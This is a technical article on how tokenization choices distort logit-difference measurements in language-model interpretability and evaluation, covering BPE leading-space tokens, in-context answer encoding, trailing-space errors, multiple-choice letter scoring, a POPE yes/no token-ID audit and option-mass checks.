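# Tokenization errors in language-model interpretability: prompt design, logit comparisons and feature labels

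## Tokens, logits and logit differences

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network arrives at those probabilities by finding which internal parts carry a given fact and what each part contributes to the answer. In a common experiment, they compare the model's scores for a right and a wrong continuation of a sentence, then alter something inside the network and compare the scores again.

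The model scores tokens rather than answers. Tokens are fixed units of text, such as a word, a word piece, a digit or a space. The tokenizer, a separate program, splits text into tokens and maps each one to a number, its token ID. Adding a space before a word is enough to give it a different ID. A researcher has to decide which tokens stand for the two answers, and a poor choice can change the experiment's result even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

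### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most of the 19 open models that *TokDrift* (2025) compares use some version of byte-pair encoding (BPE). *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how BPE learns a vocabulary. The algorithm first cuts a sample of text into chunks, usually at the spaces, and breaks each chunk into single bytes (an English letter takes one byte). It then counts all pairs of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever that pair occurs, adds the new unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. If "t" followed by "he" is the most common pair at some stage, "the" becomes a token. Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. This keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare ones into pieces, without using meaning or grammar.

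Merges can't cross chunk boundaries, so the rule for splitting text into chunks determines how spaces are tokenized. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that unrestricted merging wasted vocabulary on strings such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore barred merges between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation, but exempted the space because this compresses text considerably better. In practice the space joins the word after it to form a leading-space token, such as " the" in the middle of a sentence, and almost no space in ordinary English needs its own token. Designers can drop this convention. Liu and colleagues propose a tokenizer that allows merges across spaces late in the tokenizer's training, so that a phrase like "by the way" can become one token.

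### One word, several IDs

Radford and colleagues' expectation that their exemption would add "only minimal fragmentation of words across multiple vocab tokens" now looks optimistic. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) trained tokenizers for six languages under the usual convention and found that words stored both with and without a space took up 18 to 39% of the vocabulary. They also examined cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2022. It uses two different IDs for "to" in "to be or not to be" because the first opens the text and the second follows a space. With capitalization, a word can have six forms: lower case, initial capital or full capitals, each with or without the space. cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 of them in all six. *SPARSEUP* (2026), a paper on text retrieval,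 gives the example of Paris, which can occupy four entries: "paris" and "Paris", each with and without its space.

A word can also have a different number of tokens with a leading space than without one. Land and Meister count 5,178 words that cl100k encodes as one token in one form and as two or more in the other. A tokenizer may have a single token for " together" but split "together" into "to" and "gether". Letter case has a similar effect, which varies between models. According to *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), the Llama 3 tokenizer keeps "Running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", while the Gemma 2 tokenizer keeps both whole.

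A tokenizer encodes a given text in only one way, but many sequences of token IDs decode to the same text, and a model can generate any of them. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked models to replace marked words and sometimes got the same word back in different tokens. One model's tokenizer has a single ID for "unbelievable", 66917, but the alternative sequence 602, 8145, 179086 ("un", "bel", "ievable") decodes to the same text.

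We shouldn't assume that a trained model treats variants such as " Paris" and "Paris" as the same word. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied near duplicates, vocabulary entries that differ from another entry only in a space, a capital or a plural ending. These made up between 35 and 46% of the vocabularies of well-known models of the time. When small models were trained on a vocabulary that merged near duplicates, they got worse by about as much as if they had lost 5 to 10% of their training data. The vectors that an ordinary model learned for near duplicates had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.8 for artificial duplicates that were interchangeable by design. This is partly because " he" is a pronoun, whereas "he" without a space may be the end of "breathe". The models had only about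 100 million parameters and were trained only on English, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large systems.

### From logits to a logit difference

At each position in a text, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the logit, an unnormalised score for that token as the next one. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so it produces 50,257 logits per position. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

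$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the logarithm gives the log-probability, $\log p_i = z_i - \log Z$. The normalising term $\log Z$ is the same for every token at that position, so it cancels when we subtract one token's log-probability from another's:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (z_a - \log Z) - (z_b - \log Z) = z_a - z_b.$$

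The logit difference of two tokens is therefore equal to the difference of their log-probabilities, provided both logits come from the same position in the same run. At another position, or after a change to the prompt, $Z$ is different, so the $\log Z$ terms do not cancel.

Suppose one token has a logit of 12 and another a logit of 9. The difference is 3, and $e^3 \approx 20$, so the first token is about 20 times as probable as the second. Their actual probabilities also depend on the logits of the other tokens. If all the other tokens had negligible probability, these two would have probabilities of about 95% and 5%. If the others together had 90% of the probability, these two would have about 9.5% and 0.5%, which is still a ratio of about 20 to 1.

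The same quantity has a geometric meaning, and much of its appeal to interpretability researchers comes from that. The network's last layer leaves an activation, a long list of numbers that we can call the vector $h$. The model holds an output vector $u_i$ for every token, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two, plus in some implementations a constant $b_i$. Hence

$$z_a - z_b = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b).$$

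Apart from the constants, the logit difference is the dot product of the final activation with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The choice of tokens therefore determines the direction along which the activation is measured. If "Paris" replaces " Paris", the formula still returns a number, but for a different direction.

The final activation is also very nearly the sum of what each part of the network has added to it, a running sum that researchers call the residual stream. Each part's contribution can be projected onto the same direction, and the projections add up to nearly the total. The sum is not exact because layer normalisation rescales the activation just before the output, by an amount that depends on all the contributions together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such projections in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They acknowledged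 in a footnote that the projections were not properly scaled because of the final normalisation, but the corrections they tried gave similar correlations.

### John and Mary at the store

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, a task that has since become a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with " Mary", the name that has not appeared in the second clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines the measure for the same task with log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result by the identity above.

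*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) has an almost identical average logit difference, 3.55, and converts it to odds of about 35 to 1. That figure is a geometric mean over prompts, because the averaging happens before the exponential, and the odds on a particular sentence may be quite different. The odds can also be high when the probability of the right name is modest. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, its mean probability was only 49%. These odds leave out whatever probability the model gives to continuations such as " the" or " his".

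Researchers use activation patching to find where in the network the choice of name takes place. They copy an internal activation from one prompt's run into another's and measure the change in output. In an example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer " Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" in the second clause, and its answer is " John". Nanda runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations. He then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one position with the saved version, and measures the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the decisive information is. In GPT-2 small, it is at the repeated name in the early layers, then moves around layers 7 and 8, of 12,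 to the last word of the prompt, from which the model makes its prediction. These two locations are expected, since the prompts differ only at the repeated name and the answer has to come out at the end. It is more informative that the move is abrupt and that the information does not stop at any word in between.

The map shows only the effects of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English, both call for a name, and in both the next token begins with a space, so the experiment can't show how the model determines any of those things. Nanda considers this an advantage because it isolates one question from many.

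The direction of patching also determines what is tested. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two parts to produce the answer, restoring only one won't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one will break it.

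### Why logit difference and not probability

An experimenter could measure a patch's effect with other metrics, such as the probability of " Mary" or whether " Mary" is the top prediction. Where the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. They base this on the architecture and their own experience with patching, and offer no systematic comparison.

The architectural argument starts from the sum described above. A part of the network adds to the residual stream, so it shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. For example, a part that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already occurred twice adds 1 to the difference in favour of " Mary", whatever the rest of the network is doing. The same part can look strong or weak when measured in probability, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40,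 depending on the starting point. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. Most parts make partial contributions, and accuracy registers a contribution only when it moves the right answer ahead of its rivals, so one part among many can seem to be the only one that matters. They accept that accuracy may be the right measure for a final check on whether a proposed mechanism does the task.

Logit difference also controls for anything that raises both answers equally. If a model component only signals that a name comes next, it raises " Mary" and " John" together, and the subtraction removes its effect. Measuring only the probability of " Mary" would make that component seem to help identify the right person. The subtraction does not remove a constant preference for one name. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favoured " John" over " Mary" by about 1 logit, when the total difference was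 about 3. Swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results cancels this bias.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also grows when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. This is a danger after a corrupted prompt, where the wrong answer starts with a high logit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* rescales its results so that the corrupted value, −3.55, becomes 0 and the clean value, 3.55, becomes 1. On that scale, a patch that broke the model and left both names with equal logits would score 0.5, as though it had recovered half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits or log-probabilities separately and computing several measures.

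None of these precautions addresses the choice of tokens. Researchers who use a logit difference assume that each answer is represented by one token, that the two tokens are comparable in form, and that both are candidates at a known position. The store sentence meets these conditions by design. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens, and they ended the prompt right after "to", so that either name would come next with its leading space. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still gives the single-token answer as one reason for choosing the task. In other tasks, an answer may have several possible first tokens or may split into several tokens. A clean and a corrupted prompt may also differ in length, so that the same position number refers to different words.

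## Choosing the token that stands for the answer

In the store sentence, the token is easy to choose because each name is a single token with a leading space. For other prompts, a researcher has to get the token from the tokenizer. Encoding the answer on its own can return a token that is very unlikely to follow the prompt. The code still runs without an error, because the tokenizer always returns some ID and the model has a logit for every ID.

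### Encoding the answer inside its prompt

The safer method is in-context encoding, which means tokenizing the answer as a continuation of the actual prompt. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the answer " Paris", the steps are:

1. Encode the prompt alone. Suppose this gives $m$ tokens.
2. Encode the prompt and the answer together as one string.
3. Check that the first $m$ tokens of the second list are exactly the tokens of the first list.
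4. Take token $m+1$ of the second list as the answer's token, and read its logit at position $m$, the last token of the prompt.

The researcher repeats this for the wrong answer and subtracts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give a slightly stricter condition:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{answer}) = \text{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{answer}),$$

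where the plus sign joins two lists of tokens on the left and two strings on the right. If step 3 fails, the prompt has ended partway through a token that the tokenizer would have used for the whole text. They call this the partial token problem and illustrate it with Llama 3.2 1B, the prompt " natural language processin" and the continuation "g". The tokenizer has a single token for " processing", but it has to encode the cut-off word as " process" and "in". The model then gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training it always met the full word as one token, so the two pieces are evidence that some other word is coming.

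The condition is stricter than step 3 because the answer must also have the same tokens alone as after the prompt. Researchers who encode answers alone rely on this match, but it can fail. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) lists the encodings for a model built on Mistral. The tokenizer encodes " Yes" alone as IDs 28705 and 5592, and " No" alone as 28705 and 1770. Keeping only the first ID of each would mean comparing a token with itself, so the logit difference would be 0 on every prompt. The model's actual first tokens were 5592 and 1770.

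The likely cause is that many tokenizers made with SentencePiece, a common tokenizer program, add a space before any text, so a text that already starts with a space has one left over. Evaluation software has to allow for this. In MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, a function encodes " a" and counts the tokens. The answer needs a leading space only if there is one token, as with GPT-2. Encoding the answer in context avoids the problem because the space is then in the middle of the text.

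### A trailing space in the prompt

The most common way to fail step 3 in English is to leave a space at the end of the prompt. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one" (token 530) and completed the proverb with the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the same text required "one" without the leading space (token 505), which had a probability of 0.0000005. The most probable continuation then began with "ills".

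Log-probability falls by about 14.5, roughly four times GPT-2 small's mean logit difference in the store task. The cause is the added space, which became a separate token, number 220, that almost never comes before a common word in ordinary text. The check catches this mistake because, when the tokenizer encodes the prompt, the trailing space and "one" as a single string, it returns " one", and token 220 is no longer at the end of the prompt.

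Vieira and colleagues' formal definition of the problem applies directly to logit differences. Two continuations can start with the same characters, as " one" and " ills" both start with a space. If those shared characters are moved into the prompt, the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same for a model of characters. In GPT-2, moving the space reversed which continuation was more probable. A logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio, so a researcher who moves the space from the answers to the prompt can get a different logit difference, even one with the opposite sign, for a question that looks the same on the screen.

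The remedy is to move the space from the end of the prompt to the start of each answer. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the evaluation program lm-eval does this automatically, though its own tasks avoid trailing spaces. Another repair, token healing, removes the prompt's last token and has the model choose again among tokens that start with the removed characters. This fixes the proverb but not "Hello, worl", whose last word GPT-2 splits into " wor" and "l". After the "l" is removed, the model chooses "l" again and goes on to write "worlwide".

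Xu and colleagues point out that an English prompt ending in a complete word, with no space after it, is safe under the usual tokenizers, because their merges don't run from one word into the next. This doesn't hold for tokenizers like the one Liu and colleagues propose, where a prompt can end inside a multi-word token. It also doesn't hold for text without spaces. Across seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fell inside a token. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's. They then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied its beginning. When the supplied part stopped at such a boundary, accuracy dropped by 60 to 95%, and larger models did no better. Researchers working on Chinese or code therefore have to run the check on every prompt, including those that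 look complete.

### Multiple-choice letters

A million-fold fall in probability is easy to notice, but the effect is harder to see when a researcher compares only a few answers and all of them lose probability together. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice tests. Evaluators usually end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest next-token probability. Some published studies add a space to the end of the prompt and score the bare letter, such as "D", while others leave the space out and score the letter with a leading space, " D". In Llama 3.1 these are different tokens, with IDs 35 and 423.

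The argument for the bare letter, "X", is that the same token labels the option in the list above, so the model could answer by copying it. The argument for the letter with a leading space, " X", is that the tokenizer produces this token when the answer is already part of the text. The experiment covered 15 models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. All 15 models were more accurate with " X", and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 61.47% to 63.93%. The median gain was only 0.74 percentage points, but the top-ranked model changed. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with "X", at 82.31% to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.93%, while Qwen came first with " X", at 83.24% to Llama's 82.60%.

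Large models can be affected too, since the largest gap across all datasets was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes this gap to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, but that may be the wrong dataset. The detailed results list 63.3% against 75.0% for the same model on TruthfulQA, a gap of exactly 11.7 points.

Calibration also mostly improved. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The expected calibration error sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. This error was lower with " X" for 12 of the 15 models. For Gemma 3 4B it fell from 7.40 to 1.74, but for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct it rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

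Several variations on Llama 3.1 8B help to narrow down the cause:

| Prompt | "X" accuracy (%) | " X" accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Space before each letter in the option list | 61.89 | 63.25 |
| Five worked examples first | 63.90 | 65.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 69.64 | 70.11 |
| Options numbered 1 to 4 | 62.21 | 62.21 |

The five worked examples used the same token form as the scored answer, so the unusual split had already appeared five times in the prompt, but the gap was still nearly 2 points. After step-by-step reasoning the gap was too small to be significant, presumably because the reasoning had already made the answer clear. The numbered options are the most informative case because Llama 3.1's tokenizer has no leading-space token for a digit and splits " 1" into a space and "1". Both conditions therefore had the same input tokens and scored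 the same token, and the results were identical.

The experiment changes the prompt and the scored token together. The prompt ends with a space in the "X" condition but not in the " X" condition, so the trailing space may cause some or all of the gap.

*Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) tested different forms of the answer token. It restricted eight models to a fixed set of outputs, such as the digits 1 to 5, and compared their ratings with human ones. Outputs with a leading space agreed better with the human ratings for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but made little difference for the two Phi 3 models. Frequency may explain this. In a 16-gigabyte sample of web text and other sources, tokens with a leading space were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as the same tokens without one under the first three families' tokenizers, and 1.66 times as common under Phi's. The sample is a stand-in for the developers'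 unreleased training data, and Hamilton and Mimno don't claim to have shown a cause. They also found that a line break before the answer helped the same three families, and that the leading space made no clear difference once the line break was there. The right form of the answer token therefore depends on what comes before it, so the answer needs to be tokenized together with the prompt.

### A yes/no pair that the model never used

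Jayakumar and Thilak's audit shows what can happen when the scored tokens are entirely wrong. They were trying to reproduce a published result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, on the POPE benchmark. POPE tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. Each question has the form "Is there a snowboard in the image?", and half of the correct answers are yes. The adversarial set, one of three, asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture.

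A rule in evaluation code compares the logits of token 3582, "yes", and token 1217, "no". Neither was the model's top token on any of the 9,000 questions. The top token was " Yes" (token 3869) 3,893 times and " No" (token 1939) 5,107 times. The prompt ends with a colon after the label for the assistant's turn, so the answer begins with a space, and the model also capitalizes it.

The usual score on POPE is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of the objects present that it finds). On the 3,000 adversarial questions, F1 was 0.7608 with the two-token rule and 0.8221 with a rule that also covered the capitalized and leading-space forms, eight tokens in all. The model's outputs were the same. The whole difference came from the 1,644 questions that the model answered with " No". On 924 of them, the logit of "yes" was higher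 than the logit of "no", so the two-token rule counted a yes. The model's answer was right on 660 of these and wrong on the other 264, where the two-token rule happened to give the right answer.

F1 understates the damage because a program that always answered yes would still score 0.6667. Accuracy, calculated from the same counts, drops from 83.1% to 69.9%.

The mistake is also hard to recognize from the output, because the two unused logits, for "yes" and "no", partly followed the model's real preference. The rule never turned a " Yes" into a no, and it turned " No" into a yes on 81% of the questions where the object was present, compared with 50% where it was absent. This evidence comes from model evaluation, and the audit did no activation patching. If the same holds in an interpretability experiment, a logit difference between the wrong two tokens would give a blurred and biased version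 of the correct map, which a researcher could easily mistake for a finding.

Jayakumar and Thilak then applied LLaVA-1.5's token IDs to four other models. The table gives F1 on the adversarial set.

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two IDs | LLaVA-1.5's eight IDs | IDs from the model's own tokenizer | Search of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7608 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.7754 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 |
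| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.7074 | 0.8183 | 0.8183 | 0.6667 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.6667 | 0.0000 | 0.8521 | 0.8521 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.6674 | 0.0000 | 0.8457 | 0.8457 |

The first three models share a vocabulary, so the eight IDs still work. In the Mistral and Qwen vocabularies, the same numbers belong to unrelated strings. The eight-ID rule produced "no" for every question, which gives an F1 of zero, and the two-ID rule produced "yes" for all or nearly all of them. Neither failure gave an error message, so it is safer to derive the answer set from each model's tokenizer. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" avoids token IDs but can also fail. For InstructBLIP, the generated text did not begin with the answer, and the search picked up a word from the wrong place.

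The audit is a preprint, and its main result comes from one model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the gap may be different at full precision. The records show which of the two unused logits was higher, but not by how much. Whether the error affected earlier results is unknown. Of six papers that report improvements for this model on the adversarial set, five report gains smaller than the 6.13-point difference that changing the rule made. None of the six describes how the answers were read, and in some the answers may have been found by searching generated text, which the two-token error wouldn't affect. Jayakumar and Thilak therefore don't claim that any published gain is false.

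### Combining several forms of an answer

If a model sometimes writes " Yes" and sometimes "Yes", a single token misses part of its answer. The researcher then needs a set of tokens $Y$ for yes, a set $N$ for no, and a rule that combines each set's logits into one number. Suppose the logits are 10 for " Yes", 8 for "Yes", 9.5 for " No" and 9.5 for " no".

| Rule | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
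| Maximum | 10 | 9.5 | yes, by 0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp | 10.13 | 10.19 | no, by 0.07 |
| Sum of raw logits | 18 | 19 | no, by 1 |

The maximum takes the highest logit in each set. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend it because it matches greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, here " Yes". If that token is in one of the two sets, that set has the higher maximum.

Log-sum-exp adds probabilities. The model can output only one next token, so the probability of a yes in any form is the sum over the forms. With $Z$ as the normalising term from the softmax,

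$$\log \sum_{i \in Y} e^{z_i} = \log\big(Z \cdot P(Y)\big) = \log P(Y) + \log Z .$$

The $\log Z$ term cancels between the two sets, as it does for two single tokens, and the difference is $\log P(Y) - \log P(N)$. In the example, the yes tokens have 48.3% of the probability that the four tokens share, and the no tokens have 51.7%. Over many samples, the model would produce a no token slightly more often than a yes token, even though " Yes" is the most frequent single output.

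The maximum shows what the model would write under greedy decoding, while log-sum-exp shows which answer has more total probability. For a set of $n$ tokens, log-sum-exp is higher than the maximum by at most $\log n$, or about 1.39 for four tokens. The two rules can therefore disagree only when the two answers' maxima are close. They often were close in the POPE audit, where the average gap was 0.70 on questions that the model wrongly answered yes.

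Log-sum-exp is usually better than the maximum for measuring the effect of a patch. If a patch only moves probability from " Yes" to "Yes", the total for yes stays the same but the maximum falls, which could be misread as a drop in the probability of answering yes. However, the log-sum-exp score is not the dot product of the final activation with one fixed direction, so the projections described earlier don't apply exactly. When one form of each answer has nearly all of that answer's probability, as " Yes" and " No" probably did in LLaVA-1.5, both rules come close to the ordinary logit difference between two tokens, and the researcher can use that instead.

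Adding raw logits has no such interpretation. Softmax probabilities don't change if the same constant is added to every logit, so a sensible comparison shouldn't change either. Suppose we add a third form of no, "NO", with a logit of 1. The sums are now 18 for yes and 20 for no. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the vocabulary leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the sums −2 and −10, so the comparison now favors yes instead of no. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit changes the difference between the sums by $(|Y| - |N|)\,c$, where $|Y|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of yes and no tokens. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary zero point unless the two sets are the same size.

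When the two sets of forms are the same size, the constant cancels, but the raw sum still gives a form that the model would almost never write as much weight as the most likely one. If the logit of such a rare form drops from −5 to −15, the sum drops by 10, while the probability of the answer hardly changes. Averaging the logits instead removes the dependence on set size but still weights every form equally.

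Jayakumar and Thilak suggest deciding which forms belong in the sets by running the model on 100 questions with the exact prompt, listing the top token for each, and adding any missing form of the answer. The test takes little time and would have revealed the two-token rule immediately. It can't show how much probability lies outside the sets, which depends on the option mass.

A larger set of tokens does not always give a higher score. *RAMP* (Zeng, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the lowercase pair "yes" and "no" with the maximum over all single-token forms on 500 adversarial POPE questions. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 75.0% for SmolVLM-256M and from 85.2 to 86.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but fell from 82.4 to 78.4% for TinyLLaVA-1.1B. A scoring rule should recover the answer the model gives, even when it is wrong, so the higher score doesn't make the lowercase pair the right choice for TinyLLaVA.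 A rule that misreads the model may happen to correct some of its errors, as the two-token rule did 264 times. If TinyLLaVA writes its answers with a capital, 78.4% could be its true accuracy and 82.4% an artefact of the scoring rule. Settling this would require comparing each rule's answers with the tokens TinyLLaVA generates on all 500 questions, but *RAMP* concentrates on the scores.

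## Checking that the answer falls at the scored position

A researcher may choose the right tokens for both answers but read their logits at a position where the model is about to write something else. The logit difference can be the same in either case, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose " Mary" has a probability of 0.9 and " John" has 0.09, which gives a logit difference of about 2.3. If the prompt instead leads the model to begin with "The", the two names may have probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-10}$, and the logit difference is still about 2.3. Renormalising, which means dividing each answer's probability by the total for the permitted answers, also gives 91% and 9% in both cases.

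*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) simulates survey responses from a model's 20 most probable first tokens, keeping only the valid answer letters and renormalising their probabilities. If no valid letter has a usable probability, the procedure substitutes a uniform distribution. A model that was about to write a sentence instead of an answer letter is then recorded as having evenly divided opinions.

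### Option mass and the unrestricted top token

Option mass is the total next-token probability of the distinct first tokens of all permitted answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, write it as

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in T(c)} p(t \mid c), \qquad T(c) = \{\, t_1(o \mid c) : o \in O \,\},$$

where $c$ is the full prompt, $O$ is the set of permitted answers, and $t_1(o \mid c)$ is the first token of answer $o$ under in-context encoding. $T(c)$ is a set, so a token that several answers share counts once. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, since most of the probability then lies outside the answers on at least half the prompts. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses the same total to measure how well models keep to a questionnaire's format, and includes each answer's forms with and without a leading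 space.

The unrestricted top token is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Unlike option mass, it shows what the model would write in place of a permitted answer, but it doesn't show how much probability the permitted answers have in total. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, the top token of Falcon-7B was a permitted answer on all 64 items, although its probability was only 0.12 to 0.31 and roughly 47% of the total probability was on tokens that weren't permitted answers. The top-token and option-mass checks gave different results on only 13 of 1,024 readings.

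*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) expresses the top-token check as a difference of logits. The models tested had to recall a word from hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier, out of about 50 candidates. The "gate gap" is the highest candidate logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the "value gap" is the right candidate's logit minus that of the best wrong one. Across eight combinations of model and task, the top token was not a candidate in 0 to 46% of errors. In those errors, the value gap compares two candidates, neither of which was the model's top token.

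The closer the answers are in probability, the less probability can fall outside them before the comparison becomes unreliable. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives an example in which "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 may belong to synonyms such as "bathtub". Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. The logit difference is less certain. The measured log-odds are 0.45, but they would be 0.20 if the missing probability all belonged to "puddle" and 0.62 if it all belonged to "whirlpool bath". When the options' total probability is $10^{-9}$, this calculation gives no useful limit.

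Neither check detects a permitted token that the model uses in another sense. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with a valid letter but chooses a different one. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in evaluation software that has a model grade answers to multiple-choice questions, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. They reordered the quoted question's choices and compared 500 pairs of gradings. The model gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right choice had the same letter as that verdict, and once when the right choice was C or D.

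### A forecast that starts with an answer letter

Guo and colleagues' main experiment uses questions from a school reading test. One model writes a short note about a passage, and a reader model answers a multiple-choice question using only the note. A forecasting model is then given the note and the question, and predicts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The request for a forecast comes after the quoted question, which ends with its own instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D."

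On 120 such prompts, the top token of Qwen3-4B was an answer letter 118 times and never the start of a forecast. The median option mass was $1.42 \times 10^{-15}$. In the example that the paper prints in full, the model first answers the reader's question with "A", then gives its forecast, "50", on the next line. The model could have copied the right answer from the half of the notes that stated it, but the top token was also a letter on 58 of the 60 prompts whose notes were about unrelated passages.

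They repeated the measurement on seven models, with 64 questions and one fixed note. The last column gives the option mass after they started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about ".

| Model | Median option mass | Answer letter as top token (%) | Median option mass with the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 98.4 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | $8.1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 95.3 | 1.000 |
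| Qwen3-14B | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 96.9 | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini | $5.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 98.4 | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 46.9 | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0 | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 71.9 | 0.888 |

In a deletion test, removing the sentence "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." reduced the rate of answer letters to zero on all three Qwen3 models. Removing only the list of choices left the rate between 67 and 89%. The instruction, not the tokenizer, was therefore responsible on those models. The cause was less clear on Phi-3, where the rate fell to 50% without the instruction and reached zero only when the choices were removed too.

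The next test was whether the forecasts could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 240 passages, each model wrote its own notes, answered from them and forecast its own success. The score was the AUC, which is the probability that a passage the model got right has a higher forecast than one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.4929 at the original position (95% interval 0.4390 to 0.5458). With the added opening words, called an answer stem, it rose to 0.6152, a gain of 0.1223 (interval 0.0449 to 0.1993). The permitted answers and the renormalisation were the same in both conditions.

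The improved forecasts were still poor, with a mean squared error of 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The stem put the forecast at the scored position but didn't make the model good at forecasting. Its exact wording mattered little, since "Number: " gave almost the same AUC. Deleting the quoted instruction also raised the median option mass above 0.9998 on the Qwen3 models, but the AUC rose only to about 0.565. Two prompts with nearly perfect option mass can therefore give forecasts of different quality.

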